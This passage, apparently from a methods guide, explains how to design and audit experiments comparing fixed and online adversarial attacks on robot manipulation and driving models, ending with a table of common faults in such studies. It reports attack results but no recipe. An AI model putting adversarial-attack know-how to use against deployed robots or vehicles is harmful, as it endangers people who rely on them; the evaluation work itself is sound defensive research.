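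Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison from their work that needed 80 trials when scored as success or failure and 18 with a continuous score. Progress scores would also help when success rates are near zero, since one attack may stop the robot before it grasps the object and the other just before it reaches the basket. But they measure something slightly different from success rates, because an online attack that made the robot fail sooner, but no more often, would score as stronger.

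A run that never reaches 20 is not evidence that feedback is unnecessary. To test whether the gain from feedback is smaller than a margin $m$, the researcher could replace the bracketed difference with $m - (r^{\text{fix}}_n - r^{\text{on}}_n)$. Reaching 20 would then show that the gain is smaller than $m$.

### New scenes and a working policy

The online attack by definition uses observations of the test scene, while a fixed patch can be made without them. Testing the fixed patch on the scenes used to build it would hide one of the main advantages feedback could have. The test needs at least new starting positions, and preferably a second set of episodes with new object layouts or lighting. Feedback might add nothing in the first set and a lot in the second, so their results should be analyzed separately. The researcher should choose the patch, strength and budget using only the practice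 episodes, and should name one main comparison beforehand, because six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons and one could easily look significant by chance.

Before any attack, the policy should reproduce its published success rate. Wu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT needs a modified version of a standard software library, which has the same version number as the ordinary one. The policy also needs the image cropped in a particular way. A researcher who got either wrong might blame the patch for failures that the setup caused.

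The scoring also needs a check. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of the 200 scenes in its benchmark counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had really acted. A robot that did nothing would therefore score 2.5%. If the success rate under attack were 5%, half of the successes could be errors of this kind. Running a motionless robot through every episode would identify these errors.

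### Faults that readers can find in the tables

*BadWAM* compares an attack that recomputes its perturbation before every prediction with random noise of the same size over 40 tasks. One policy succeeded in 98.1% of clean runs, 71.0% with random noise and 61.5% under the attack. Random noise therefore accounts for 27 of the 37 points lost, which the clean and attacked rates alone don't show. The comparison doesn't include a fixed optimised perturbation, so the remaining 10 points could come from optimised content, from feedback or from both.

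Unequal search effort can be easier to miss. In the driving study by Teymoorianfard and colleagues, the success rate for changing the model's reasoning reached 89% when the attacker could try many garbled inputs, but 62% when the car was driving and the attacker got one random input per step. We can't tell from this gap whether driving makes the model more robust, because the attacker also lost the chance to search.

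The table lists the faults most likely to invalidate a claim about attacker feedback.

| Fault | How it shows in the tables | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack responds to the run | "Closed-loop" results, but every perturbation is fixed before the run | Feedback was never tested |
| No fixed optimised perturbation | Rows only for clean, random and online | Feedback can't be separated from content |
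| No random control of equal size | Rows only for clean and optimised | Occlusion or noise may explain the failures |
| Both attacks near zero | Success of 0% to 5% in both rows | A tie says little about feedback |
| Unequal visibility | Different bounds, patch sizes or image-similarity scores | The stronger attack may just change more pixels |
| Unequal search | Different query counts, or the best of several tries in one row | Effort may explain the gap |
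| Free computing time | Seconds per perturbation exceed the time between predictions | The gain may vanish on a moving robot |
| Non-significance read as equality | "Comparable" results with no margin or interval | The study may have been too small |
| Too few independent units | Thousands of episodes, but few tasks or a single patch | The interval is too narrow for a general claim |
| Testing on construction scenes | No separate column or count for new scenes | The fixed attack looks better than it would elsewhere |
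| Broken baseline | Clean success well below the published rate | Some failures come from the set-up |
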